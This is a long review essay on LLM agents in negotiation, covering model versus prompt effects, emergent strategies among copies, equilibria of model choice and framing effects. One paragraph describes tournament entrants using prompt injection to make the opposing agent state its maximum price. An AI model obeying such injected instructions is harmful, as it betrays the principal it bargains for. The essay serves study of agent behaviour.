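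A model that bargains hard in one role and gives way in the other may be reacting to the wording of its prompt. Buyers and sellers in this study read different prompts, because each role has its own information and its own formula for profit. If some phrase in the buyer's prompt makes Qwen hold firm but doesn't affect GPT-5.2, the 91% measures Qwen's response to that phrase rather than a general tendency to push prices down. Liang and Xu therefore present the shares as behaviour under one set of prompts. The set-up does affect the results: when the agents could exchange only numbers, the buyer's share for GPT-5-mini rose from 42% to 51%. The order of the three companies stayed the same after this change and after discounting was removed from the prompts, so it doesn't depend on one version of the set-up. Attributing the pattern to the models would still require testing many paraphrases of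 both prompts, or using a game in which both sides can read the same prompt.

### The author of the prompt

Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) asked people to write instructions for buying and selling agents that all ran on one model. The outcomes varied at least as much as those between human bargainers, even though a shared model replaces each person's own skill and nerve and so might be expected to make outcomes more alike. Much of the variation depended on who wrote the prompt. Liang and Xu summarise the result by saying that differences among principals carry over into delegated outcomes and grow larger.

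Imas, Lee and Misra use the term "machine fluency" for a person's ability to instruct an agent so that it acts on that person's objectives. This skill differs from bargaining, because a good haggler may rely on timing and tone that never make it into a prompt. Someone too timid to hold firm in person may still write clear limits for an agent to follow.

A poor price doesn't prove poor fluency, though, because principals may want different things. In a marketplace that Anthropic ran for its employees, one participant asked his agent to help him be "thought of as nice and not a haggler". If his agent sold cheaply, it did what he wanted. Like skill, such preferences vary with the person writing the prompt, so the agents may not all have the same goal. To measure fluency, an experimenter has to give everyone who writes a prompt the same objective, for instance by paying them according to the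 price.

The largest test of prompts was a competition at MIT, which Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and colleagues describe in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025). Participants wrote and refined prompts for negotiating agents, which then played each other in a round-robin tournament. The scenarios ranged from a simple sale to contracts with several issues. MIT Sloan says the competition was inspired by Robert Axelrod's prisoner's dilemma tournaments of around 1980. Participants came from more than 40 countries. According to Liang and Xu, 286 people took part and their agents played 182,812 negotiations.

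Warm agents did better on all the main measures, while dominant agents were especially good at claiming value. An agent can be both warm and dominant, for example by being friendly while holding firm on price.

These findings are less certain than the 182,812 games make them look. They compare prompts, and 286 people wrote those prompts, so the relevant sample for linking a prompt's traits to its success is in the hundreds, which is still respectable. The lack of random assignment is a harder problem, because people who wrote warm prompts may also have written more careful ones. As in *PieArena*, the results also depend on the mix of opponents. Warmth may help when most opponents respond to it, but a tournament full of agents designed to exploit friendly opponents could reverse the result.

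Some entrants used methods that have no human counterpart. They told their agents to reason step by step before replying, or tried prompt injection, which means putting instructions in a message in the hope that the other agent will obey them as if they came from its own principal. For example, a seller's agent could tell the buyer's agent to state its maximum price. If this works, the seller's agent earns more without bargaining better in any ordinary sense, so a tournament score reflects both skill at negotiation and skill at manipulating language models.

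### Which matters more?

Few studies vary both the model and the instructions, but Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) did so with real goods. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell and how they wanted their agents to negotiate. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted items, haggled and closed deals in a shared marketplace without consulting anyone. In the run whose trades people carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

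Anthropic ran the market four times. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, a random draw gave each person either Opus or the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20, so these differences were about 13% and 12% of the price.

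The tone of the instructions had no clear effect. Some people asked for hard bargaining ("negotiate hard and lowball at first", in one case), but their agents were no more likely to sell an item and didn't pay less when buying. Aggressive sellers did get about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more in their interviews. Once Anthropic controlled for these asking prices, the effect of the aggressive tone was no longer statistically significant.

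This comparison was better suited to detecting the effect of the model than the effect of the instructions. Anthropic assigned the models at random and could compare the same person's results with each, but people chose their own instructions. Those who told their agents to be tough may have owned different things or wanted different deals. The instructions could also have had a modest effect that wasn't statistically significant in a market of 69 people. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) addressed many of these problems in a later market, where employees in six offices each brought a book to exchange. The researchers re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with other models and other instructions, and the model again affected the negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

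Both markets used only Claude models. In Project Swap, the main shortfall came from agents' limited knowledge of their principals' preferences, which meant an agent could bargain very well for the wrong book. Neither a better model nor a tougher prompt supplies that knowledge. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of the books agreed with its principal's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

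The supply-chain study seems to point the other way. The discount factors in the prompt had the largest effect on the division, and Liang and Xu attribute 90% of the explained variation in the buyer's share to them. The buyer got 40% on average when the seller was much more patient, and 71% when the buyer was much more patient. But the only other factors in their calculation were the kind of buyer, the first proposer and the model's tier, so it left out the company that made the model. The gap between OpenAI's and Alibaba's averages is also about 30 points, so in self-play the company affected the division about as much as the discount factors did. All the factors in the calculation together explained only 15% of the total variation, so the discount factors explained about 13.5% of it.

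Changing a discount factor had a far larger effect than asking for toughness did in Project Deal. One explanation is that an agent can use a discount factor to compare an offer now with a better one later, whereas "negotiate hard" leaves the model to decide what hard means, and it may fall back on its usual behavior. In Project Deal, higher asking prices accounted for nearly all of the extra money that aggressive sellers made, which fits this explanation, but the higher prices could equally reflect better goods. An instruction about what to propose also seemed to raise an agent's win rate in the four-player conquest game. The warmth effect in the MIT competition is a counterexample, if tone really caused it.

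Both agents also read the discount factors, so an impatient buyer's opponent knew that the buyer was impatient and could hold out. A principal can't count on this advantage in practice. If it privately tells its agent to be more patient, the other side won't know, and the gain may be smaller.

The people in Project Deal mostly didn't notice which model they had. They rated Opus's deals 4.05 for fairness and Haiku's 4.06, on a scale where 4 is fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. A principal who sees only the final deal can't tell what a different agent would have got, so customer dissatisfaction is unlikely to expose a weak agent.

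### When the other side can go elsewhere

Markets fall between two-party and multi-party bargaining, because each deal has two sides but either can look for another partner. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models each ran a simulated business for a year and bargained with hundreds of suppliers. Claude Opus 4.7 captured the largest share of the available price range (81%) and Kimi K2.6 the smallest (60%). The suppliers followed six patterns of behaviour, from yielding to stubborn. Average results differed by 20 points across the models but by only 5 across the kinds of supplier, so the buyer's model mattered much more than the kind of supplier.

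A model's rank was less stable than those averages suggest, moving by as much as 13 places out of 18 from one kind of supplier to another. A firm that buys mainly from stubborn suppliers could pick the wrong agent if it relied on the overall ranking.

The stubborn suppliers also attracted less business, an effect that no two-party game could have shown. They made up 48 of the 424 honest suppliers, or 11%, but received only 4.8% of the spending, while each of the five easier kinds received at least 14%. The suppliers may have differed in other ways, but the simplest explanation is that the agents bought from sellers who made concessions. A seller that opens at three times its cost, as o3 did, does very well when the buyer has no alternative, but it might sell much less when it has a few hundred rivals.

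Google's models give another reason not to assume that a model will bargain in a larger group as it does in a small one. In the supply-chain games, Gemini-3-Pro bargained aggressively, claiming 82% to 92% of the surplus in its first offer. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was among the most obliging players in the four-player conquest game. The two games differ in much more than the number of players, and the model versions differ too. But agents in the conquest game needed allies, and demanding 90% of the gains would have made allies hard to find.

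## How agents that start alike come to act differently

Copies of one model with the same prompt and goal can still end up bargaining differently. After a few rounds, one may hold out while another gives way. They may have developed different strategies, or they may be following the same strategy from different positions.

### From a chance remark to a tough bargainer

Suppose three copies of one model, A, B and C, must all agree on how to split 90 points. A speaks first and says it needs 35, though by chance it might have said 30 on another run. B and C, unlike A, have to respond to an existing demand, and they reply that they could accept 28 and 27. On A's next turn, its context includes a firm demand that worked, so it will probably keep making firm demands. By the third round A looks like a tough bargainer, although nothing in its prompt made it one.

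*Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) defines symmetry breaking as the ability of agents with a single shared policy to act differently even though they observe the same thing. If such agents move at the same time and without any randomness, they all do the same thing. Randomness lets them act differently, and so does taking turns, because the second agent can respond to the first. Most bargaining games have both randomness and turns.

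A difference in the text helps only if it changes what the agents do. In *Theory of Scene* (2026), copies of one model each choose a target, and an agent gets its target only if no other agent has chosen it. At temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely next word, the copies never completed an episode. Assigning them public roles as leaders and followers didn't help. They did better when each agent predicted which targets the others would choose.

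A difference must also stay in the prompt to last until the next round. In the simulation in *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026), each agent's prompt includes its latest encounters with each neighbour, with what both did and what the agent earned. The record stays there even if the neighbour moves away. If the memory length is set to zero, the agent decides from its current situation alone. Deleting everyone's records would likewise make A, B and C interchangeable again.

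The other agents' replies can then enlarge the difference, as happened when B and C lowered their demands. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* reports a link between opening and final prices, which suggests that an early accident can affect the final deal. But replies can also shrink a difference. If B and C had both insisted on 30, A would have had to lower its demand or lose the deal.

### The history-swap test

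An emergent strategy is a way of bargaining that nobody wrote into the prompt. Agents have emergent strategies in the weak sense if they all follow the same bargaining rule but act differently because their histories differ, and in the strong sense if they would respond differently even to the same history.

To find out whether A and B follow different rules or only have different histories, an experimenter can save both agents at a point where A is tough and B is soft, swap their histories, and run each many times from there. If A now gives way and B holds out, the toughness came from the history, so the strategies differ only in the weak sense. If A stays tough with B's history, the two agents follow different rules.

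If A and B are copies with the same prompt, and "history" covers everything else the program shows the model, then A with B's history is identical to B. Swapping their histories must therefore swap their behavior, apart from random variation. The test is informative only if each agent keeps some of its own information. For example, an experimenter could swap the public record but leave each agent its private notes, to see whether the notes alone keep A tough. Agents that continue to train as they play could also differ even when given the same history, because they would no longer be copies.

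Whether the notes count as part of the agent or part of its history is partly a matter of definition. For the principal's practical purposes, an agent that has kept notes for months is tough, but it will stop being tough if somebody deletes the notes.

Nobody seems to have tested how bargaining agents change when they receive another agent's memory or persona. The closest study is *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026), in which fifty agents, all running Qwen3.5-122B, communicated freely on three simulated social platforms. Each agent had its own persona prompt and wrote its own memory, and none had a goal. In twenty pairs of agents, the researchers transferred either the memory or the persona from one agent to the other. Across many personality measures, either transfer moved the recipient about 60% of the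 way towards the donor, and memory moved it slightly further. All twenty pairs included the same agent, which had a strongly authoritarian persona, so the relative effects of memory and persona might differ in other pairs.

The researchers also swapped the memories and conversations of some agents and restarted the simulation. The authoritarian agent had fallen silent by then, and the agent that received its memory also stayed silent, despite keeping its own persona. Across four such transfers, recipients moved an average of 93% of the way towards the donor in their choice between private messages and public posts, but only 32% in their choice of partners. The agents' different personas may have limited the effect, so conduct should transfer more completely between copies with the same prompt.

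Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, ran a partial version of the test. Eight agents belong to two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. After ten rounds of sharing points, each agent divides ten points among itself, a member of its own group and a member of the other group. Chen replaced the ten rounds with scripted histories and measured favouritism, defined as the points for the agent's own side minus the points for the other side.

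When the script showed each group favouring itself, 14 of 15 OpenAI models favoured their own group by 5.6 to 9.0 points. When it showed everyone splitting evenly, favouritism was between 0 and 1.6 points. When it showed the agent's own group favouring the other side, all 15 models favoured the other side too, by 0.8 to 9.0 points. The same model therefore acted in opposite ways depending on what it had seen, as the weak sense predicts.

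One of Chen's scripts showed the agent only its own past choices. In 13 of the 15 models, an agent that had apparently favoured its group before continued to do so, by 4.5 to 8.2 points. The same effect would keep A tough in the example, because A's earlier demand is part of the text it continues.

*New Model, Old Habits* (2026) describes the reverse experiment, in which the history stays the same and the model changes. It hypothesizes that the new model may pick up the old one's reasoning patterns and habits from that history. If so, when a firm upgrades its negotiating agent but keeps the old agent's history, the new agent could still negotiate somewhat like the old one.

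### When it pays to be different

Copies of an agent can start to differ by accident, but self-interest can also favour differences between them. Suppose that agents meet in pairs and each plays either tough or soft. Two tough agents get 10 each, and two soft agents get 50 each. When a tough agent meets a soft one, the tough agent gets 70 and the soft one gets 30. It is not an equilibrium for all the agents to play the same way, because an agent could get 70 instead of 50 by switching to tough when the rest are soft, or 30 instead of 10 by switching to soft when the rest are tough.

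If a share *p* of a large population is tough and agents meet at random, the average payoffs are

tough: 10*p* + 70(1 − *p*) = 70 − 60*p*

soft: 30*p* + 50(1 − *p*) = 50 − 20*p*

Tough and soft agents both earn 40 on average when *p*, the share of tough agents, is one half. Tough agents earn more than soft ones when *p* is below one half, and less when it is above. Self-interested agents will therefore tend towards an even mix, even though they would all earn 50 if everyone were soft.

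The loss comes entirely from meetings between two tough agents, which make up a quarter of all meetings. A tough agent and a soft one get 100 points between them, as two soft agents do. If every pair could decide in advance which agent would be tough, the average would be 50 again, though half the agents would get only 30.

In a small group, tough and soft agents don't earn the same amount. Suppose four agents each meet the other three. Two tough and two soft agents are still in equilibrium, but each tough agent meets only one tough opponent, while each soft agent meets two. The tough agents average 50 points per meeting and the soft ones about 37, so all four have a reason to try to be one of the two tough agents. The calculation covers only meetings between two agents, so it ignores the risk that a majority coalition leaves a tough agent out.

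Biologists call this kind of contest the hawk-dove game. *Insuperable strategies in two-player and reducible multi-player games* (2025) explains that the game's mixed equilibrium can be read in two ways. Half the agents may always be tough, or every agent may choose at random before each meeting. In the second case all agents have the same strategy, even when two of them act differently. *Emergence of polymorphism in stochastic evolutionary games* (Nunn, Ortgiese and Rogers, 2026) points out that the deterministic theory does not distinguish between the two cases. An experimenter can tell them apart by watching each agent over many meetings.

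*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) analyses agents that treat their own change of plan as evidence that similar agents will make the same change. Exact copies that know they are copies and reason this way can also avoid conflict, because they choose whatever is best when everybody does it, which here is being soft. The similarity need not be perfect. If an agent in a soft population puts the chance that its opponent would switch along with it at *b*, it expects 10*b* + 70(1 − *b*) from switching to tough. That is less than the 50 it gets from staying soft whenever *b* is above one third. But exact copies are rare, because they need the same model, surrounding software and prompt, which agents of two rival firms will seldom share.

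Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, tested copies of the same model in such games. They told each of two instances that the other ran the same model and asked it to maximise its own reward. Each instance made one move, without communication. The games included chicken, which has the same structure as the tough-and-soft game. They scored joint payoffs on a scale where −1 is the worst possible total, 0 is the total in the worst symmetric equilibrium, and 1 is the best possible total. In the tough-and-soft game, 40 points each would score 0 and two tough agents would score −1.

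Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna scored well in chicken, while most of the eleven smaller open-weight models scored close to 0. The high scores don't show that a model's two copies took different roles, because two agents that both yield get as high a total as a pair in which only one yields. The game in which both players gain only by choosing different actions is a better test. The two hosted models also did well in that game, but several of the smaller models scored below −0.5 because both copies kept making the same choice.

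### Ten agents on a grid and twenty at a bar

*Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality Through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2024) describes an early experiment with ten copies of Llama 2, a small model from 2023. The copies differed only in their names and starting positions on a grid. For 100 steps, each agent sent messages to others nearby, rewrote its own memory, and chose whether to move. The agents' memories became less alike, while the messages within each cluster of agents converged on a few topics. The agents also took a 93-question personality test before and after the experiment. At the start, eight of the ten gave identical answers to every question, and nine had the same personality type. By the end, the ten agents had five different types among them.

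This result is less impressive than it sounds. The test assigns a type based on which half of each scale the agent falls in, and the initial scores were near the middle on three of the four scales, so a small shift could produce a new type. The test prompt also included the agent's memory. Ten different memories could easily produce ten different sets of answers even if the rule for turning memory into answers never changed, which would be emergence only in the weak sense. The agents also had no payoffs and nothing to bargain over.

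The El Farol bar problem comes closer to a conflict of interest. Everyone wants to go to a bar, but it's only pleasant if fewer than 60% of them turn up. If they all follow the same deterministic rule and see the same information, they all go or all stay at home, so they need to differ. According to *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), earlier work by Whitehead showed that simple agents that learn from rewards should sort themselves into those who always go and those who never do. Such agents would differ in the strong sense, because learning has changed their rules. The same paper finds that language-model agents coordinate no better than people or simple programs in this kind of contest.

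In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put 20 GPT-4o agents on a grid with a bar in the middle and ran the simulation ten times, for 1,000 steps each. Some agents stayed outside until the end. In one run, Agent 18 deliberately left when the bar was crowded, with the stated aim of creating more space. Attendance usually settled slightly above 12 agents, the number at which the bar became uncomfortable.

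Agent 18 may stand out only by chance, since 200 agents took part over the ten runs and one of them was bound to leave more often than the rest. Takata and colleagues also found that the same agent would invite others on its way to the bar, talk about waiting when it was outside, and sound excited once inside. They read this as adaptation to the situation rather than fixed roles. The prompt gave the agents no task or payoff, so the experiment can't show that self-interest made them act differently.

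Their crowding figures also need careful interpretation. Agents inside the bar chose to stay put in 76.5% of steps when it was comfortable and 42.4% when it was crowded. Among agents outside, the share rose from 39.0% to 81.2%, although only agents inside received direct feedback about crowding. Some of that rise may have occurred because the agents that were keen to enter had already done so by the time the bar filled up, leaving outside those that tended to stay where they were.

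*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) reports that when a shared resource was scarce, mixing different models and letting agents learn individually increased overload, while forming tribes reduced it. When the resource was plentiful, the same mixture brought overload close to zero.

### Five coding agents and one shared machine

*SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from actual negotiation. Five coding agents each have to rebuild a program from its executable file and documentation. They can run code only on one shared machine, and each has its own 25-minute deadline and 1,000 credits. In every round, each agent states which place it wants in the queue, for how long, and what it bids. It can then send private messages before everyone votes on the order. Agents are instructed to treat bids as the main criterion but are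 given no other rule for sharing. A run lasts up to four tasks.

Kumar and colleagues tested eight models and used language models to classify what happened in each round. The table gives the percentage of rounds with each behaviour for five of the eight tested models.

| Behaviour | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K2.6 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading favours over time | 19 | 13 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
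| Forming a coalition | 14 | 10 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Loyalty to a coalition | 11 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Renegotiating a settled order | 21 | 8 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Making a rule for later rounds | 19 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Putting the shortest job first | 44 | 32 | 26 | 41 | 14 |

Loyalty here means passing up a better option to honour a standing arrangement. One agent that kept an earlier promise wrote that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment". In another case, an agent's arbitrary suggestion to break ties by task number became a norm because it was in the record, and a different agent later cited it as the board's established rule.

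When the experimenters erased the memories of GLM-5.3 agents, the rates of favour-trading, coalitions, loyalty and appeals to reputation all fell to zero. These habits therefore depended on the agents' histories, which again fits the weak sense. But erasing histories and measuring rates across whole groups doesn't show that one agent became loyal while another became an opportunist. The experimenters didn't swap two agents' memory files between tasks to see whether their loyalties switched too, but that test would be easy to add.

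Small advantages didn't always grow. When one GLM-5.3 agent started with 500 extra credits, it won first place in 45% of rounds while it had more than two thirds of its budget, but in only 11% once it had less than a third. An agent with no advantage would win 20% of rounds. The advantage lasted with some other models. Alliances could also fade, and some ended in bidding wars. Kumar and colleagues suspect that their own design contributed to this, because the report that agents write after each task encourages them to drop any strategy that didn't complete the task.

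### Variety without different strategies

Some evidence also suggests that language models vary less in their behaviour than people do. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) reviews comparisons of models with people in strategic games. Most of these compare typical behaviour, such as how generous or cooperative the players are. Only one listed result directly concerns variety. In a market experiment by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, models differed less from one another than people did. That experiment is only weak evidence that models vary less in general, and it doesn't show whether they do in bargaining.

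Teo proposes that models reproduce the textbook solutions of well-known games, while people deviate from them because they can't do the full calculation. If so, copies of a model would cluster around the same solution. Teo also predicts that a model's next move in a repeated game won't depend on its own last move, after controlling for the state of the game. Chen's results fit badly with this prediction, because most models continued a pattern when they saw only their own past choices.

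*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) similarly reports that each of the twelve models was either entirely uncooperative in the prisoner's dilemma or far more cooperative than people, who cooperate in roughly 20% to 50% of choices. Copies of a model at either extreme have little room to differ in how often they cooperate.

Visible variety in how agents act may not affect the result. In *Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026), five agents negotiated a regulation for up to 15 turns, after which an authority would decide anything still unresolved. On each turn an agent could support, oppose, concede, counter or exit. Of 315 runs in which agents kept no structured notes, 314 ended without agreement. GPT-5.2 agents with reasoning on made only counterproposals, in the same sequence every time. DeepSeek V3.2 agents with reasoning on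 varied much more in a scenario about electricity cuts. All 15 runs followed different paths and agents softened their positions in 14 of them, but none reached agreement.

Changing the temperature between 0.3 and 1.0 made no difference to how the runs ended. The outcomes did change when each agent kept a short private ledger of concessions, open issues and its view of the others, with 141 of 180 runs ending in agreement. Giving the agents a ready-made summary of who had softened had no such effect. Andric doesn't regard the ledger agents as realistic either, because they compromised almost every time. The agents also had different briefs, and the study measured variety between runs rather than between copies in the same role.

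Interaction can also keep copies alike. In Chen's live games, GPT-6 Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies, so it appeared to have no tendency to take sides. But when a script showed each group favouring itself, the model favoured its own group by 5.6 points. Every live game had opened with even splits, so the agents saw no favouritism and kept splitting evenly. They didn't diverge as A, B and C did because there was no early difference for the replies to enlarge.

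Chen concludes that apparent group identity is conformity to observed behaviour. Conformity makes members of the same group act more alike, but two groups with different early rounds can still come to act differently. Conformity also has limits. Eleven of the 15 OpenAI models favoured an outsider who had been generous to them over a member of their own group who had been stingy. Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity towards the other group but mostly did not copy favouritism towards its own.

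Agents seem to develop stable differences more reliably when someone builds differences into them. *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (El Kandoussi, 2026) found distinct patterns of behaviour across 208 runs of group discussions among seven different models. Removing the supporting instructions from the prompts largely eliminated these patterns, leaving the agents about as similar as a group running one model. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) used a group guessing game in which the agents couldn't talk to each other. Giving each agent a persona produced stable differences between them, but these differences complemented each other in serving the group's goal only when the prompt also told the agents to think about what the others might do.

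## How far outcomes can be predicted

Before a negotiation starts, a principal usually knows which model will bargain for it and what the prompt says, and may know how that model did against others in tests. This helps predict the result, but less than a ranking of models suggests, because a change in the game or the wording can reverse the ranking.

### The strength of the models

*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, ICML 2026) reports on more than 5,000 games played by over 30 models, with up to ten agents in a game. The agents divided items, bargained over a treaty, or drew up a shared budget. The paper measures a model's capability by its Elo rating on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. A lead of 100 points means people are expected to prefer the higher-rated model's answer about 64% of the time.

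As capability rose, the agents jointly captured more of the possible gains, but the stronger agents also took more from the weaker ones. Suppose two weak agents create a surplus of 60 and split it evenly. If a stronger agent replaces one of them, the surplus might grow to 80, with 55 going to the stronger agent and 25 to the weaker one. The group gains 20, but the weaker agent's principal loses 5. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn that choosing a more capable agent doesn't guarantee an improvement for everyone.

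They place the shift from fair to exploitative play within the range of current frontier models. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (April 2026), a Princeton thesis, defines "fair" by two standards. For items and treaties, it uses the Nash bargaining solution, the deal that maximises the product of the parties' gains over their fallbacks. In the 90-point game, an even split gives a product of 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000, while a split of 48, 21 and 21 gives only 28 × 1 × 1 = 28. A proposer that gets 48 is 18 points above its fair share. For the shared budget, the standard is Lindahl cost sharing, under which each party pays in proportion to what a project is worth to it. If a project costs 90 and is worth 100 to A and 50 to B, A pays 60 and B pays 30.

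The agents' total payoff fell when their interests competed more. Another version of the abstract of *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* reports that greater capability sometimes stopped helping when competition was high. A larger budget for reasoning before each reply didn't reliably help either. But in the supply-chain games, the one older model that reasoned at length signed far fewer loss-making contracts than its peers. Reasoning may help a model avoid arithmetic errors but not get a better deal from a competent opponent.

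The evidence is thinner for groups of more than two agents. The thesis calls its results for these groups preliminary, but suggests that a stronger agent's advantage can persist or grow as agents form coalitions or settle on options that stand out. The thesis and the conference paper also differ on which game protects weak agents. The thesis found the strongest signs of exploitation in item allocation and diplomatic accords, whereas the conference paper describes treaty bargaining as the game whose outcomes stay most stable when agents differ in capability. Both may be right if they measure different things, but the evidence does not yet justify relying on a treaty format to protect a weaker party.

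Capability also predicted how much surplus the models captured in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*. The oldest tier of models captured 91% of the possible surplus, but delay reduced this to 65%. A Bayesian benchmark, which settled faster, captured 100% before losses from delay and 96% after them. These figures come from self-play, where both sides are equally strong, so they can't show whether a strong model would have exploited a weak one.

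*LLM Rationalis?*, by contrast, finds that more capable models didn't negotiate better. It compares people with four language models, including in six scenarios where one side has more power. With only four models, a trend would have to be very strong to show up, so the evidence from more than 30 models deserves more weight. The paper also finds that the models' offers stayed at the extremes of the range of possible agreements, whatever leverage they had. Predictions based on the parties' fallbacks, as in the 90-point game, will be wrong if the agents ignore those fallbacks.

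Abdelnabi and colleagues found an early sign that capability matters when they mixed GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5 in the six-party project game. All agents had cooperative instructions. The success rate was 81% when GPT-4 played every party, 62% when GPT-3.5 played the parties that stood to benefit, 50% when it played the proposer, and 20% when it played everyone. With about 20 games per condition, the drop from 81% to 50% is a little over two standard errors, while the drop to 62% could easily be chance. A weak proposer probably does the most damage because its final offer is the only one that counts. GPT-3.5 was also bad at adding up its own score. With each model's best prompt, 19% of GPT-3.5's proposals fell below its own threshold, compared with 1.4% of GPT-4's.

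In the mixed groups, GPT-4 agents could also earn more than GPT-3.5 agents in the same role. But even this large capability gap depended on the prompt. When the prompt included every reasoning step, GPT-4 succeeded in 15% of games and GPT-3.5 in 20%. Someone who had tested both models only with that prompt would have predicted no advantage for GPT-4.

Project Deal, the marketplace for employees' belongings, gives a better idea of how unequal agents affect their principals. Anthropic found 44 items that sold in both mixed runs, once through Opus and once through the weaker Haiku. Opus got $3.64 more on average. One seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did.

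Raw averages exaggerate how much more Opus sellers got from Haiku buyers than from Opus buyers. The averages were $24.18 and $18.63, a difference of $5.55, but Anthropic estimates a difference of only $2.45 for the same item, so more than half of the raw difference probably comes from what the agents were selling. Anthropic acknowledges that even the smaller estimate could be too high if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities.

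It is also unclear whether the stronger agents made the market as a whole more productive. The two extra deals per Opus user are a lot compared with the average of between five and six per person in the main run, but Haiku users might otherwise have made some of them. An item was about seven percentage points more likely to sell with Opus, but a difference that large would arise by chance nearly 6% of the time.

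### Choosing a model as a move

A principal that knows its rivals will also pick good agents needs more than a ranking of models, because its best choice depends on theirs. In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, a 2025 workshop paper, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues treat the choice of model as a move in a larger game, which they call a meta-game. They have pairs of models divide items that each side values differently, record the average payoffs in a table, and look for equilibria.

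Suppose principals can choose model A, model B or a rigid program that never lowers its demand. The table shows the row agent's average payoff against the column agent.

| | Against A | Against B | Against the rigid program |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 45 | 25 |
| B | 52 | 48 | 20 |
| Rigid program | 70 | 30 | 0 |

Everybody using B is an equilibrium, because each principal gets 48 and would get only 45 by switching to A or 30 by switching to the rigid program. If everybody uses A, each gets 50, but a principal could get 70 by switching to the rigid program. Its regret, the most it could have gained by choosing differently, is therefore 20. If the experimenter had tested only A and B, the regret would have been 2, and everybody using A would have looked close to an equilibrium.

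Welfare is the total payoff, which is 100 when two A agents meet and 96 when two B agents meet. An agent is envious if it values the other side's items more than its own. If A gets a book it values at 6 and the other side gets a lamp that A values at 9, A is envious even if the other side places little value on the lamp.

The example has other equilibria. In one, four ninths of principals use the rigid program, the rest use A, and everyone averages about 39, much like the mix of tough and soft agents described earlier. The table alone doesn't determine which equilibrium will occur, so someone who knew every payoff exactly might still be unable to predict the outcome.

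Smithline and colleagues compared nine language-model variants against simple rules and against agents trained by trial and error. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o had the best combination of welfare and fairness and were the hardest to exploit. The Gemini and Claude models showed systematic weaknesses against a rigid strategy called Tough. More strategic guidance in the prompt reduced blatant mistakes.

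Giving in to a rigid opponent can be rational. In a single negotiation, an agent that will get 25 from a deal and nothing otherwise should take the 25. But if others know that it gives in, they have a reason to send rigid agents, which hurts its principal. A tournament among polite, flexible models would miss this weakness, so it helps to include a few crude, rigid strategies.

Each payoff in such a table is an average over a limited number of games, so an equilibrium may depend on chance. Smithline and colleagues estimate this uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling their own results. A harder problem is that the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of parties. Nine models form 45 different pairs, counting each model with itself, but 165 groups of three and 3,003 groups of six. If the seats differ, as in the project game, there are over half a million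 ways to fill six of them. *CoopEval* (2026) also lets each player choose a model, and its published tables again cover two players.

### The same game in other words

A payoff table is useful for predicting how agents will play only if they would play the same way when the game is described differently. *Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) compared four simple two-player games described as a business meeting between chief executives with the same games, with identical payoffs, described as a conversation between friends.

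In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated in the business version and cooperated 98.7% of the time in the friends' version. LLaMa-2's cooperation rate rose from 3.3% to 91.3%, and GPT-3.5's from 8.7% to 32.3%. In a game where cooperating is best whatever the other player does, GPT-4 always cooperated in both versions. The story affected GPT-4 most when self-interest conflicted with the common good.

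The measure of stability is

*R* = 1 − *D*/log 2,

where *D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. *R* is 1 if an agent acts equally often in each way under both stories, and 0 if its choices never overlap. For GPT-4 in the prisoner's dilemma, the rates above give an *R* of about 0.05. GPT-3.5 had the highest scores overall, mainly because it cooperated fairly rarely in either story. A high *R* therefore makes an agent easier to predict without making it good at bargaining.

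Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues read these cooperation rates off charts that Lorè and Heydari had published, covering 7,200 decisions, and ran no models of their own. To be cautious, they shrank every effect by 30%, which left an average rise in cooperation of 30.7 percentage points and an average *R* of 0.783. Without the shrinkage, the rise is about 44 points. The 30% is a stress test rather than an estimate of the error in reading the charts, and the reported margin of about one point either way doesn't cover that error.

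The friends in the second story were also "aiming for compromise", which is close to an instruction, so some of the shift could come from agents following that wording rather than from the change of setting. All three models are several generations old. The basic effect also occurs in people, who cooperate at different rates depending on whether experimenters give the prisoner's dilemma a communal or a commercial name.

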